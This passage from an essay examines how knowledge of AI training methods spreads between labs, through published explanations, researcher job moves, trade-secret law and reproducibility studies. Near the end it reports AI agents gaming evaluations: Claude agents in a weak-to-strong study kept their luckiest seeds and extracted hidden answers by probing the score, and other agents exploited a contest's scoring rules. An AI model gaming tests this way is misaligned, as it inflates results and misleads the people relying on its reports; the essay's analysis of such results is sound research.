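The examples so far involve training methods, but interpretability research can also advance AI capabilities as a side effect. The example people in AI safety cite most is Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3.

Most language models use attention, which compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. H3, from December 2022, replaced most of the attention with state space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text, so doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the work. State space models had been poor at recall. Earlier that year, Anthropic researchers had described "induction heads", parts of a network that find the previous occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. H3's designers used that account to sketch how a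 small attention model solves a recall test, and gave their own model components to store earlier items and compare them with new ones.

A safety-minded lab published its work on induction heads, and within a year researchers elsewhere had used the explanation to design H3, a different kind of model, without receiving any tuned settings. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, quotes a passage from the H3 paper that credits this work. It also quotes the acknowledgements of a follow-up called Hyena, whose designers wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without research of this kind and other help.

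A sceptical commenter replied to the post that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to the best models or still worked at larger scale. When pressed for exceptions, commenters named a few basic parts of modern networks, including attention and better ways to represent word positions. The post's author also doubted that designs like H3 would win out.

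That doubt now looks too strong, although H3 itself never became a standard design. The 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* combines attention with Mamba, a later state space model that builds on H3's layout. How much of this the work on induction heads caused is less clear. Researchers were developing state space models before that work appeared (H3's name refers to an earlier method called HiPPO), and without it they would still have had good reason to look for another way to fix the recall problem.

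Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that the sceptics overlook many more cases. Two of his examples come from odd behaviour in attention. Language models tend to direct a lot of attention at the first few words of a text, whatever those words are. Researchers who noticed these "attention sinks" found that a model can handle very long text with limited memory if it always keeps those first words. Image models were using dull patches of background as scratch space, which left artefacts in their internal maps of the picture. Giving them a few blank "register tokens" to use instead removed the artefacts and improved the models. Potts also credits careful study of how models represent word positions with helping to make today's very long inputs possible.

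Potts's list of advances that involved interpretability is long partly because he counts any close analysis of how networks learn and behave, including informal analysis mixed with intuition and trial and error. It would be hard to find an advance that didn't involve interpretability under that definition. Most safety researchers use the word to mean the formal study of circuits inside networks, which has a much shorter list of advances, and Potts urges the field to "book some more concrete wins". The broad definition is still the relevant one for the question of spread, because an AI system that explains why training runs behave as they do would produce this informal kind of analysis, and both of the attention findings were simple enough to pass on in a sentence.

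### How much labs still publish

The labs that release their models' weights tell outsiders a good deal about how they train them. Moonshot published a proof, its code and intermediate versions of Moonlight, and DeepSeek disclosed the details of its version of Muon, including the value 0.18. Some companies gain directly when a method spreads. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, publishes software support for Muon and figures for how fast it runs on its chips.

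The leading closed labs publish less. Epoch AI had to guess how much compute went into o1, and its guess depends on an assumption about which model OpenAI started from. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and was delaying "strategic" ones on generative AI by six months. Moonshot took Muon from a contest to a 16-billion-parameter model in less than five months, so a six-month delay is a substantial head start, though the finding still becomes public eventually.

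Closed labs read what others publish. Epoch AI points out that big labs still follow the academic literature, and one of the inventors of Polar Express told the Simons Foundation, without naming any models, that it is used in "frontier-scale" language models. Jordan now works at OpenAI, but that doesn't establish what OpenAI uses to train its models.

Openness also changes with business strategy. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed one, with open versions to follow "eventually". Alibaba also showed signs of becoming less open. Baidu, by contrast, released its ERNIE 4.5 model openly, citing DeepSeek's example. For now, papers mostly spread explanations from universities and open labs to everyone, including the leading labs. Much of what the leading labs learn about training has to reach others in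 different ways, most obviously through researchers who change jobs.

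## Spread through researchers who change employers

A researcher who leaves a lab loses access to its code and its records of past runs. Unless she breaks the rules, she takes to her next job only her skills and what she remembers.

### What fits in a researcher's head

A researcher who changes employers after two years of working on training at a lab that publishes little will remember principles, such as the µP rule for learning rates. She will also remember short recipes, such as Moonshot's rescaling of Muon's adjustments and the three coefficients in Muon's formula. She probably won't remember a table of forty settings, and she certainly can't reproduce from memory the code that determines what those settings do.

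She will also remember which experiments failed, which can be useful even if she never learned why. Someone who remembered only the 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found in its 700 experiments could tell a new employer to try those first. At five minutes a trial, skipping the other 680 saves about 57 hours on one chip. That saving is trivial, but it would be large at a lab where each trial occupies hundreds of chips for days.

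The list of 20 changes is a search result, and a researcher can take it to a new employer without any explanation of why the changes work. How easily she can take something with her depends mostly on its length. Explanations tend to be short, but so are some search results.

She also takes tacit skill, including skill at running searches. She may have a good sense of what range to try for each setting, how long a trial must run before its score is informative, and which gains on small models tend to disappear on large ones. This skill makes black-box search work better at her new lab, on that lab's own training stack. So even if every configuration were worthless outside the lab that found it, as premise 3 says, researchers who change jobs would still spread some of the benefits of search.

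Once a researcher joins a new lab, her explanations spread more easily than her skill at running automated searches. She can explain a principle to a room full of colleagues in an hour, but her skill with searches mainly helps the people who work beside her.

### Engineers, patents and California law

Economists have often used patents to study how knowledge moves, because a patent names its inventors and cites earlier patents. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) examined patents that cited important semiconductor inventions. Only certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, produced an unusually high share of the citations to their own inventions, which indicates that knowledge stayed local there. Almeida and Kogut also tracked major patent holders as they changed firms, and found that these moves influenced how knowledge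 passed between local companies.

Patents are public, so an engineer anywhere could have read the same descriptions. Citations still clustered where engineers changed jobs, which suggests that reading was often not enough. But we can't tell from a citation what the engineer brought with her. She may have understood a principle, known how to make a difficult process work, or just known that the earlier patent existed.

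AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed Silicon Valley engineers' frequent job changes to the region's culture, which she contrasted with that of Route 128, a rival cluster of technology firms outside Boston. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, attributed them to the law instead. Massachusetts enforced non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to join or start a competitor for some time after they leave. California did not, because its law voids any contract that stops a person "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind", as quoted by Vanderbilt Law School.

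California's rule dates from the 1870s, when the state was trying to make one legal system out of Spanish, Mexican and English law. Because the state did not adopt the rule to help technology firms, Gilson could treat the two regions as a natural experiment. But the comparison covers only two regions, and they differed in other ways. Gilson warned that other places might not succeed just by copying the rule.

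The Cato Institute's *Should Noncompetes Be Enforced?* reports that a man in California's computer industry is 56% more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian. This statistic sometimes appears in the debate about noncompetes, but both work under the same state law, so the comparison can't show what that law does.

Gilson's account also complicates the argument about explanations. By 1999 scientists could announce a discovery to the whole world online, yet technology firms still gained from being near each other. Gilson argued that the formal idea behind an innovation spreads easily over any distance, while the skill needed to develop and use it spreads best when people move. An explanation of training is much closer to the formal idea. Once a lab has published one, a departing researcher adds only the related know-how. Her move matters more for explanations that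 her old lab has kept secret, and for skills that nobody there could have written down.

### What AI workers bring to a new employer

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tested whether companies gain by hiring AI workers from firms that already employ many of them. They used keywords in job titles and descriptions to identify about 1.2 million AI workers in 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023, then studied hiring by 3,502 public companies.

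For each company, the researchers averaged the AI share of the workforce at the firms it had hired from, weighting each firm by the number of people it had supplied. Suppose a company hires three AI workers from a firm where 2% of the staff work on AI, and one from a firm where 10% do. Its score is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. The researchers compared these scores with sales, after allowing for materials, capital and the company's own workforce, including its AI workers.

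Companies with higher scores did sell more. The estimated contribution was only about 0.5%, compared with 2% to 3% in earlier studies of information technology (IT) workers. But AI workers made up about 0.2% of the workforce and IT workers about 2%, so Wang and colleagues conclude that, relative to the number of workers, the AI effect is two to three times as large. (Their rounded figures give a ratio of between 1.7 and 2.5.)

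Hiring from AI-heavy firms still had a positive effect on the hiring company's sales when the researchers checked for the possibility that successful companies are simply better at such hiring. They used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete clauses, which affect who can move but shouldn't otherwise affect the hiring company's sales.

The gains seemed to depend on where the workers came from. When Wang and colleagues accounted for whether the previous employer had a flat hierarchy, or relied heavily on prototypes and controlled experiments, that employer's AI share no longer had a statistically significant effect. They suggest that people from such firms do more varied work and learn what works by trial and error. If so, these workers bring mostly the kind of skill that helps with searches.

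The study's measure of flatness is questionable. It divides a firm's total staff by its number of management levels, which can't exceed 12. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 50 employees and five levels scores 10. A high score may therefore reflect little more than a firm's size. The sample also covers AI workers of every kind, few of whom would have trained a leading model, and sales are a very indirect measure of what anyone learned about training. The study is decent evidence that AI workers carry something valuable between firms, but it can't show whether that is explanations or skill.

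Most AI workers who change employers go to a small share of the firms that hire them. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, mapped job changes in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. Among firms that hired AI workers from other firms in 2022, the top tenth received 73.0% of them, up from 55.8% in 2010. The firms most central to AI hiring change fairly often. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of them kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% of the most central firms in the rest of the labour market. A finding that spreads through job changes is therefore likely to reach a small, shifting group of companies well before it reaches the whole industry, if it ever does.

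### From universities into companies

Many AI researchers have also left universities for companies, and they publish less afterwards. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. After permanently leaving academia, researchers wrote on average 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. Their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia.

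Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found a similar fall among computer scientists who joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM. Five years after the move, their output of AI papers had dropped by about 46% relative to researchers who took tenure-track university posts. The authors estimate that these moves reduce the number of AI papers by about 1,050 a year. They caution that this estimate may be too high, because some researchers may have published more than usual just before moving in order to get hired. The movers also produced more highly cited AI papers than before, so the loss of useful knowledge may be smaller than the loss of papers.

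Publishing also helps researchers make these moves. Miserocchi and colleagues used submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its referee reports, to compare accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar backgrounds and reviews. An acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. So a university researcher may publish a useful explanation of training, then do the follow-up work at a company that keeps it private. Other labs would have to wait for the company to publish that work, or hire someone who had worked there.

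### Moves between the leading labs

Several well-known researchers moved directly between rival AI companies in 2025 and 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Google lost two in one month in 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind today's language models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Meta spent heavily on recruits for its superintelligence group, but several soon left, some for OpenAI. In 2025, Meta also hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist.

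Knowledge can also return to the lab where it started, as Lilian Weng's career shows. She left OpenAI, co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and then became the fourth co-founder to leave it within a year. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help to improve later ones.

These people are famous, and good counts of ordinary researchers are harder to find. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, but Apple mainly makes devices, so it is hard to tell from this figure how many of them know how to train large models.

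Losing an experienced researcher can make a lab worse at training, whereas publishing an explanation does not. Axios notes that departures interrupt projects that depend on institutional knowledge and on teams that have worked together for a long time. Some of what the new employer gains may therefore be a loss to the old one, so job changes can spread skill between labs without raising the industry's total by as much as the new employer's gain suggests.

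### What the law lets a researcher take

American trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It does not give an employer ownership of a researcher's general skill and experience, such as a talent for working out why a training run has failed, even if she gained them on the job. The rule that links learning rate to a network's width is in a published paper, so anyone can use it. But an unpublished account of why one ordering of the training data works better than another could be a trade secret, even if she memorised it instead of copying a file.

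In 1999 Gilson worried that the doctrine of inevitable disclosure would amount to a non-compete clause imposed by the courts. Under the doctrine, a judge could keep someone from taking a job at a rival because she would inevitably use her old employer's secrets there. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 limits this approach. To restrict someone's new job under the act, a judge needs evidence that the employee threatens to misuse a secret, beyond the fact that the employee knows it.

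A dispute between two AI companies nearly tested how the law treats knowledge of training methods. Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and in September 2025 also sued OpenAI, which had recruited him. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted secrets related to xAI's Grok 4 model because it was behind in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and in post-training techniques that Li understood. The later version of the complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

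Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets case against OpenAI twice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that in February 2026 she wrote that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time. In June she ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she did not let xAI amend its complaint again.

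Neither ruling settled whether Li took or passed on any secrets. In xAI's separate case against Li, the court issued a temporary restraining order. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* says the court had found that xAI was likely to succeed on its claim against him, though this finding was preliminary. After the second OpenAI ruling, heise online's *AI secrets* reported that the lawsuit against Li and an FBI investigation were continuing.

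Apple is suing OpenAI and claims, according to Axios, that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of prospective hires. If Apple can prove this, its case will look different from xAI's, because asking about a secret project by name is much more pointed than asking someone to describe past work.

A company that can show that one of its secrets got out must still connect that secret to its rival's actions. Sarah Tishler, a litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, says that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the alleged secrets, and that downloaded files would not be enough on their own. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls proof of use one of the hardest questions in such cases.

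Proof of copying would probably be hardest to find for an explanation held in memory. Copying a file of settings may leave a download record, and an investigator could look for the same unusual numbers in the rival's code. A researcher who remembers why a method works leaves no such record, and her new colleagues will turn the idea into settings of their own. They can also say, perhaps truthfully, that they had already worked it out. In practice, the law therefore protects code and long configurations better than explanations, which gives some support to premise 1. But it gives a lab no claim over a former employee's general skill at running searches.

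## Whether a description is enough to reproduce a gain elsewhere

Premise 2 is that a lab that receives an explanation can use it to make better models. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a direct test of this, with AI agents in place of the receiving lab. They gave the agents written descriptions of improvements that people had already made to a training script and measured how much of each improvement the agents could reproduce.

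### Nineteen records and three kinds of hint

The improvements came from the speed contest that produced Muon. By May 2025 contestants had set 21 records and cut the training time to under three minutes. In each task, an agent gets the script that set one record and tries to match the time of the next. One of the 20 steps between records came entirely from a newer version of PyTorch, so the researchers dropped it, leaving 19 tasks.

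The agents worked either without help or with hints in up to three forms. The first was pseudocode, an outline of the new code that skips language-specific details. The second described the change in ordinary prose, and the third was a miniature research paper. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them. All three mainly describe what changed, so the experiment tests descriptions in general, including those that don't explain why a change works.

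The score is the fraction of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

The step that introduced Muon cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a gain of 6.5 minutes. An agent that cut it to 28.8 minutes would save 2.6 minutes and score 2.6 ÷ 6.5, or 40%.

The researchers tested four models with five ways of organising the search for a faster script, and repeated every combination three times. Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the speed-up on average. The table shows the averages with hints, as ranges across the five search methods.

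| Hint | o3-mini (OpenAI) | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Prose | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Mini-paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

o3-mini did far better with pseudocode than with prose, and adding prose to the pseudocode usually made its results worse. Pseudocode was also the best single hint when the researchers pooled all the models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with the mini-paper than with pseudocode under four of the five search methods.

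DeepSeek-R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none. Without a hint it tended to leave the script almost unchanged, which did no harm, but with one it seems to have attempted complicated changes and written faulty code. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scripts crashed less often than the other models' scripts but recovered less of the speed-up than o3-mini's, so Gemini was probably writing safe code that didn't carry out the hint's main idea.

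Giving the models more background material didn't help either. Record 12 depended on FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that may have been too new to appear in their training data. When the researchers added an article about the tool, with examples, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10% to 6% and R1's from 9% to 7%.

These scores probably understate what a lab could do today, since all four models date from around early 2025 and a lab has engineers who can work on a problem for weeks. But the test was also easier than a real lab's task, because each agent started from the exact script that the hint was about, on the same kind of machine, whereas a lab has to fit the change into different code. The records were also public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

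### When agents built on their own code

Another experiment did change the starting code. Zhao, Magka and colleagues had o3-mini, with its best search method and all three hints, work through the records in order, adding each improvement to the script it had written for the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. It had recovered 60% of the second when it started from the contestants' script.

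One reading is that a description becomes less useful the more the reader's code differs from the code it was written for. That would weaken premise 2, because no two labs have the same code.

Accumulated bugs are an equally good explanation. The agent's first script recovered only part of the gain, so it may have contained mistakes or lacked something the later changes relied on. A lab's training stack, by contrast, works, even though it differs from its rivals'. This experiment used one model and three repeats, and it can't separate the two explanations. Doing so would require giving agents a sound script that a different team had written independently.

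### What newer agents do with an explanation

Nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models on the same 19 tasks. The nearest equivalent is *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents could turn an expert's explanation into a fast GPU kernel. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's main calculations on a chip, so faster ones make training quicker.

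The experts' guidance had three levels: the mathematical idea and why it leaves the answer unchanged, how data should move through the chip, and the low-level techniques. It left out the experts' code and tuned parameters, which the agents had to find by trial. This guidance is much closer to an explanation without a configuration than the speed-contest hints were.

One of the 26 tasks is Muon's central formula, which the kernel applies five times to a matrix of, for example, 4,096 by 11,008 numbers. The obvious program does two multiplications with this large matrix at each step. According to the guidance, each step amounts to multiplying the large matrix by a smaller square one, so a program can combine the small matrices first and then apply the result to the large one. It does so after the second step, to keep rounding errors from building up, and again after the fifth. This reduces the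 multiplications with the large matrix from ten to four.

Across five models, the explanations raised the share of tasks with a correct kernel from 93.1% to 98.5%. For three leading models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol), they raised the average speed-up from 1.69x to 2.49x. The agents still left out parts of the experts' designs. An AI judge compared their code with those designs and gave 57 out of 100 to code written without the explanations and 70 to code written with them.

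Recent agents can benefit from an explanation, at least when they work on the chip the expert had in mind. But a kernel is much easier to check than a training method, because its output is either right or wrong and a timer shows whether it is faster. A change to training may help a little or only seem to help, and the receiver needs many runs to tell which.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* suggests that this checking matters a lot. The company ran 18 models on a related contest that counts training steps instead of minutes, with no hints or internet access. Almost all of them found similar ideas, and by the company's own analysis they differed mainly in how well they tested them. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one unlucky run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost one technique twice because of its own bugs. A lab given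 a correct explanation could miss the gain in the same way.

Without any description, the best model in that experiment, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting script and the human record. If receivers can get that far alone, an explanation adds less. But other estimates are much lower. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by Intology, which builds AI research agents, coding agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress.

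### Published changes in somebody else's code

Researchers had trouble reproducing each other's gains long before agents tried. By 2021 they had published many changes to the transformer, but the best-known models used very few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues investigated why in a 2021 Google study, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt more than 40 variants in one codebase, on a model with 223 million parameters, and kept nearly all the training settings the same.

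Most of the changes gave no meaningful improvement. Of the changes that helped, some were small, such as a different activation function (the formula a unit applies to its total before passing it on). Others made the model slower or gave it more parameters. A third group had been developed in the same codebase the researchers used for the test, including the Switch Transformer, which stores many parameters but uses only some of them for each piece of text.

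The success of this third group suggests that a method works best in the code where it was developed. But William Fedus, Yi Tay and Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent methods in this group, were also on the team that ran the test, and their unwritten know-how may have mattered as much as the code. The Switch Transformer also had about five times as many parameters as the standard model, which could account for its gain.

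To check whether they had built the other methods wrongly, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new versions were correct. To check whether the methods needed different settings, the team tried 25 configurations of one of them, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat its first result, and the better one reduced its error from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the ordinary transformer's 2.182.

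Narang and colleagues concluded that many changes probably don't transfer between codebases. Some of the original gains may also never have existed, because the inventors were lucky or compared their method with a weak baseline. The experiment doesn't show how many failures were of each kind. The difference matters for the argument about explanations, because a real gain still improves its inventors' models even if it works only in their codebase.

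Either way, a competent outsider could read and rebuild these published methods, but most of them didn't help in another lab's code. Premise 3 is the same claim about searched configurations, but it was apparently just as true of many ideas that people came up with and explained in writing.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, which tested 19 newer changes at the Chinese company Tencent on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Six seemed to help, but some may have done so by luck. If all 19 changes were useless and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. Two remained after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. One of those two then failed to train in all three attempts on a model with 3 billion parameters.

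Their results at the larger size are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. All seven promising changes whose training runs finished at that size beat the baseline, including two that had been indistinguishable from it in the smaller model. The strict correction may therefore have rejected some real gains. But the evidence is weak because the researchers trained the larger baseline only once, and if that run did poorly by chance, all seven changes would look good.

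They also used one set of training settings throughout, which puts any method that needs its own settings at a disadvantage. They could build only a simplified version of one method, HyperConnections, because their shared code didn't support the rest. This version did worse than the baseline. A lab that tried the method in similar code might conclude that the idea was bad without having tested all of it.

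### Claimed and measured speed-ups

Optimisers offer a cleaner comparison because their inventors usually claim a specific speed-up over AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten rivals to AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned every optimiser separately, including AdamW, changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that clearly reduced the error.

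| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up | Measured on smaller models | Measured at 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2x | 1.3x to 1.4x | about 1.1x |
| Soap | 1.4x | 1.3x to 1.4x | about 1.1x |
| Mars | 2x | under 1.2x on average | – |
| Cautious AdamW | 2x | under 1.2x on average | – |
| Sophia | 2x | no significant gain | – |

The averages for Mars and Cautious AdamW cover all the optimisers that, like AdamW, adjust each parameter separately. At 1.2 billion parameters, the faster optimisers no longer improved scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

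Most of the claimed speedup that failed to reproduce came from badly tuned baselines. Several papers had compared their optimiser with AdamW at the learning rate from OpenAI's GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters by changing only the learning rate. Soap's inventors were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately, and their claim was the closest to the measured result.

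Sophia failed for a different reason. Its inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their data loader did not fully shuffle the text. With that loader, AdamW worked best at a much lower learning rate than it does on well-shuffled text. Once Wen and colleagues shuffled the text fully and retuned AdamW, Sophia's advantage more or less disappeared in models with under half a billion parameters. A reader could not have foreseen this from Sophia's mathematics, which builds on Newton's method.

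Hardware can also determine which optimiser performs better. In similar comparisons run at about the same time, Semenov and colleagues found that Mars beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to batch size. In their most thorough tests, Semenov and colleagues used batches of at most about 100,000 tokens, which suit a few chips. Wen and colleagues had 128 smaller chips, which needed batches of at least 400,000 tokens to run efficiently. Small batches give noisier signals, and Mars is designed to reduce noise. This explanation is provisional, and the two groups also chose different learning rates, but it shows how two competent labs could read the same description and reach opposite conclusions.

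The result for Muon conflicts with Moonshot's estimate that it nearly halves the compute a lab needs. Moonshot compared Muon with AdamW only at about 20 tokens per parameter, while Wen and colleagues went up to 160 on their largest model and 320 on two smaller ones. From their runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW for a 7-billion-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. The later tests with 30 and 72 billion parameters count against that prediction, and several labs would hardly have chosen Muon for their flagship models if it made training slower. But we can't infer Muon's compute multiplier from labs' decisions to adopt it, and for large models the multiplier could be close to Moonshot's 1.9x or well below it.

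### What the receiving lab has to add

A lab that reads about a new method has to implement it in its own stack and then find settings for it. It can't safely reuse the settings from its old method. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimiser. Some methods take less work. As models grew, only the learning rate had to be retuned for Muon, compared with four settings for AdamW. A description that tells the reader which settings to retune can save a great deal of computing, but the lab still has to run the search, which it can do without understanding why the best values work best.

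A lab trying to reproduce a gain also has to tune its existing method as carefully as the new one, or it will adopt changes that only beat a weak baseline. It has to repeat its runs too, because a small gain can be luck. In Zhao, Lu and colleagues' experiment, luck could have explained any gain below about half a percentage point.

Their runs give a rough idea of how much machine time a test takes. Training the 1.2-billion-parameter model once took an eight-chip machine about 16 hours, and the 3-billion-parameter model took two machines about three days. Suppose a lab trains the old and new methods three times each at the smaller size, then once each at the larger. That is 96 hours on one machine plus six days on two, or 16 machine-days, before any tuning. A leading lab could easily do this for every promising paper, including the majority that fail, while a university group might manage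 it for one or two.

Premise 2 therefore holds mainly for labs that already have plenty of chips and people who can tell a bad idea from a bug, and even they should expect a smaller gain than the inventors reported. AI agents may make it hold for other labs too. The three leading models in *D2K-Bench* did the expert's programming from an explanation alone, and a small lab could pay to use the same models over the internet, though it would also have to pay for the test runs.

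## Whether search results stay with the lab that found them

Premise 3 is that configurations found by black-box search lose their value outside the training stack that produced them. If that is wrong, publishing a search result helps rival labs about as much as publishing an explanation, and there is little reason to treat the two differently. The premise is most plausible for lists of tuned numbers. AI agents now also return rewritten code and whole training methods, which may transfer better to other stacks.

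### Why tuned settings fail elsewhere

Settings depend on each other. With AdamW, each step shrinks a model's weights by the learning rate times the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, that is 0.01% per step. A second lab that copies the weight decay but keeps its own learning rate of 0.0005 gets half the shrinkage. A search over fourteen settings finds values that work well together, but they may work badly in code that holds some of those settings at different values.

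The best values also change with the model and the data. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had an AI agent run about a hundred experiments on the design of an image classifier. The agent started with a model of 5.8 million parameters and pictures in 10 classes, then moved to one of 22 million parameters and pictures in 100 classes. Three of its choices were wrong for the second task. The table gives the differences in percentage points of accuracy.

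| Technique | What it does | Small model, 10 classes | Larger model, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Blends pairs of training images | Better without, by 0.68 | Better with, by 0.77 |
| Label smoothing | Trains the model to be slightly less than certain | Better without, by 0.13 | Better with, by 0.30 |
| Drop-path | Skips random parts of the network during training | Better without, by 0.46 | Better with, by 0.60 |

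The agent reused its old choices and retested them only after the researchers told it to. This was a single run, and some of the differences are small enough to be chance. The model and the data also changed together, so we can't tell which mattered.

In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) changed only the length of training. They gave AI agents up to 100 trials of 10 minutes each to make Karpathy's script more efficient, for example by using less text or fewer adjustments. Then they trained six of the winning programs for an hour without altering them. After 30 minutes, one program had used 1.0 billion tokens of text to reach a score that the original script needed almost 1.8 billion to reach. But by the end of the hour, all six were worse than the original script, which scored 0.9295 bits per byte (lower is better), while they scored between 0.9365 and 0.9765.

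The searches had tuned the programs for short runs. In one program, the learning rate dropped to its floor of 2% after about 27 minutes, and in another it reached zero after 24, so these models learned little or nothing for the rest of the hour. An engineer who looked at the learning-rate schedule could probably fix this quickly, but someone who ran the programs unchanged would have done better with the original script.

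Search results also depend on hardware. The number of chips affected which optimiser won in the re-tests described earlier, and the vendor Verdent warns in its guide to autoresearch that the best configuration will differ between an H100 and a consumer graphics card.

Searches can also adapt to their scoring rules. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that tuned an optimiser for the version of the speed contest that counts training steps. One agent's best program scheduled its learning rate over 3,050 steps, but the model reached the target at around step 2,920. The contest's rules don't penalise stopping early. A lab that trains its models to the end of the schedule would probably want different values.

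Luck causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a search tries 150 equally good methods whose scores vary by chance along a bell curve. The best score will be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average, and that advantage will disappear when a second lab tries the winning method. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha reports that Karpathy acknowledged that running hundreds of experiments against one set of test data risks this kind of overfitting.

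### A method that failed on Claude

The result that seems to fit premise 3 best comes from Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. The task is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. In the main test, these models judged which of two chat replies was better.

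The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% right and the student would get 80% after training on correct labels, a method that brings the student to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' score may be somewhat inflated, because they could submit unlimited attempts and use the test results to guide their search. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest run. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a separate maths task, one agent ignored the teacher and had the student pick the most common answer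 to each problem, which was usually right. This would not help a lab whose data lacked that pattern.

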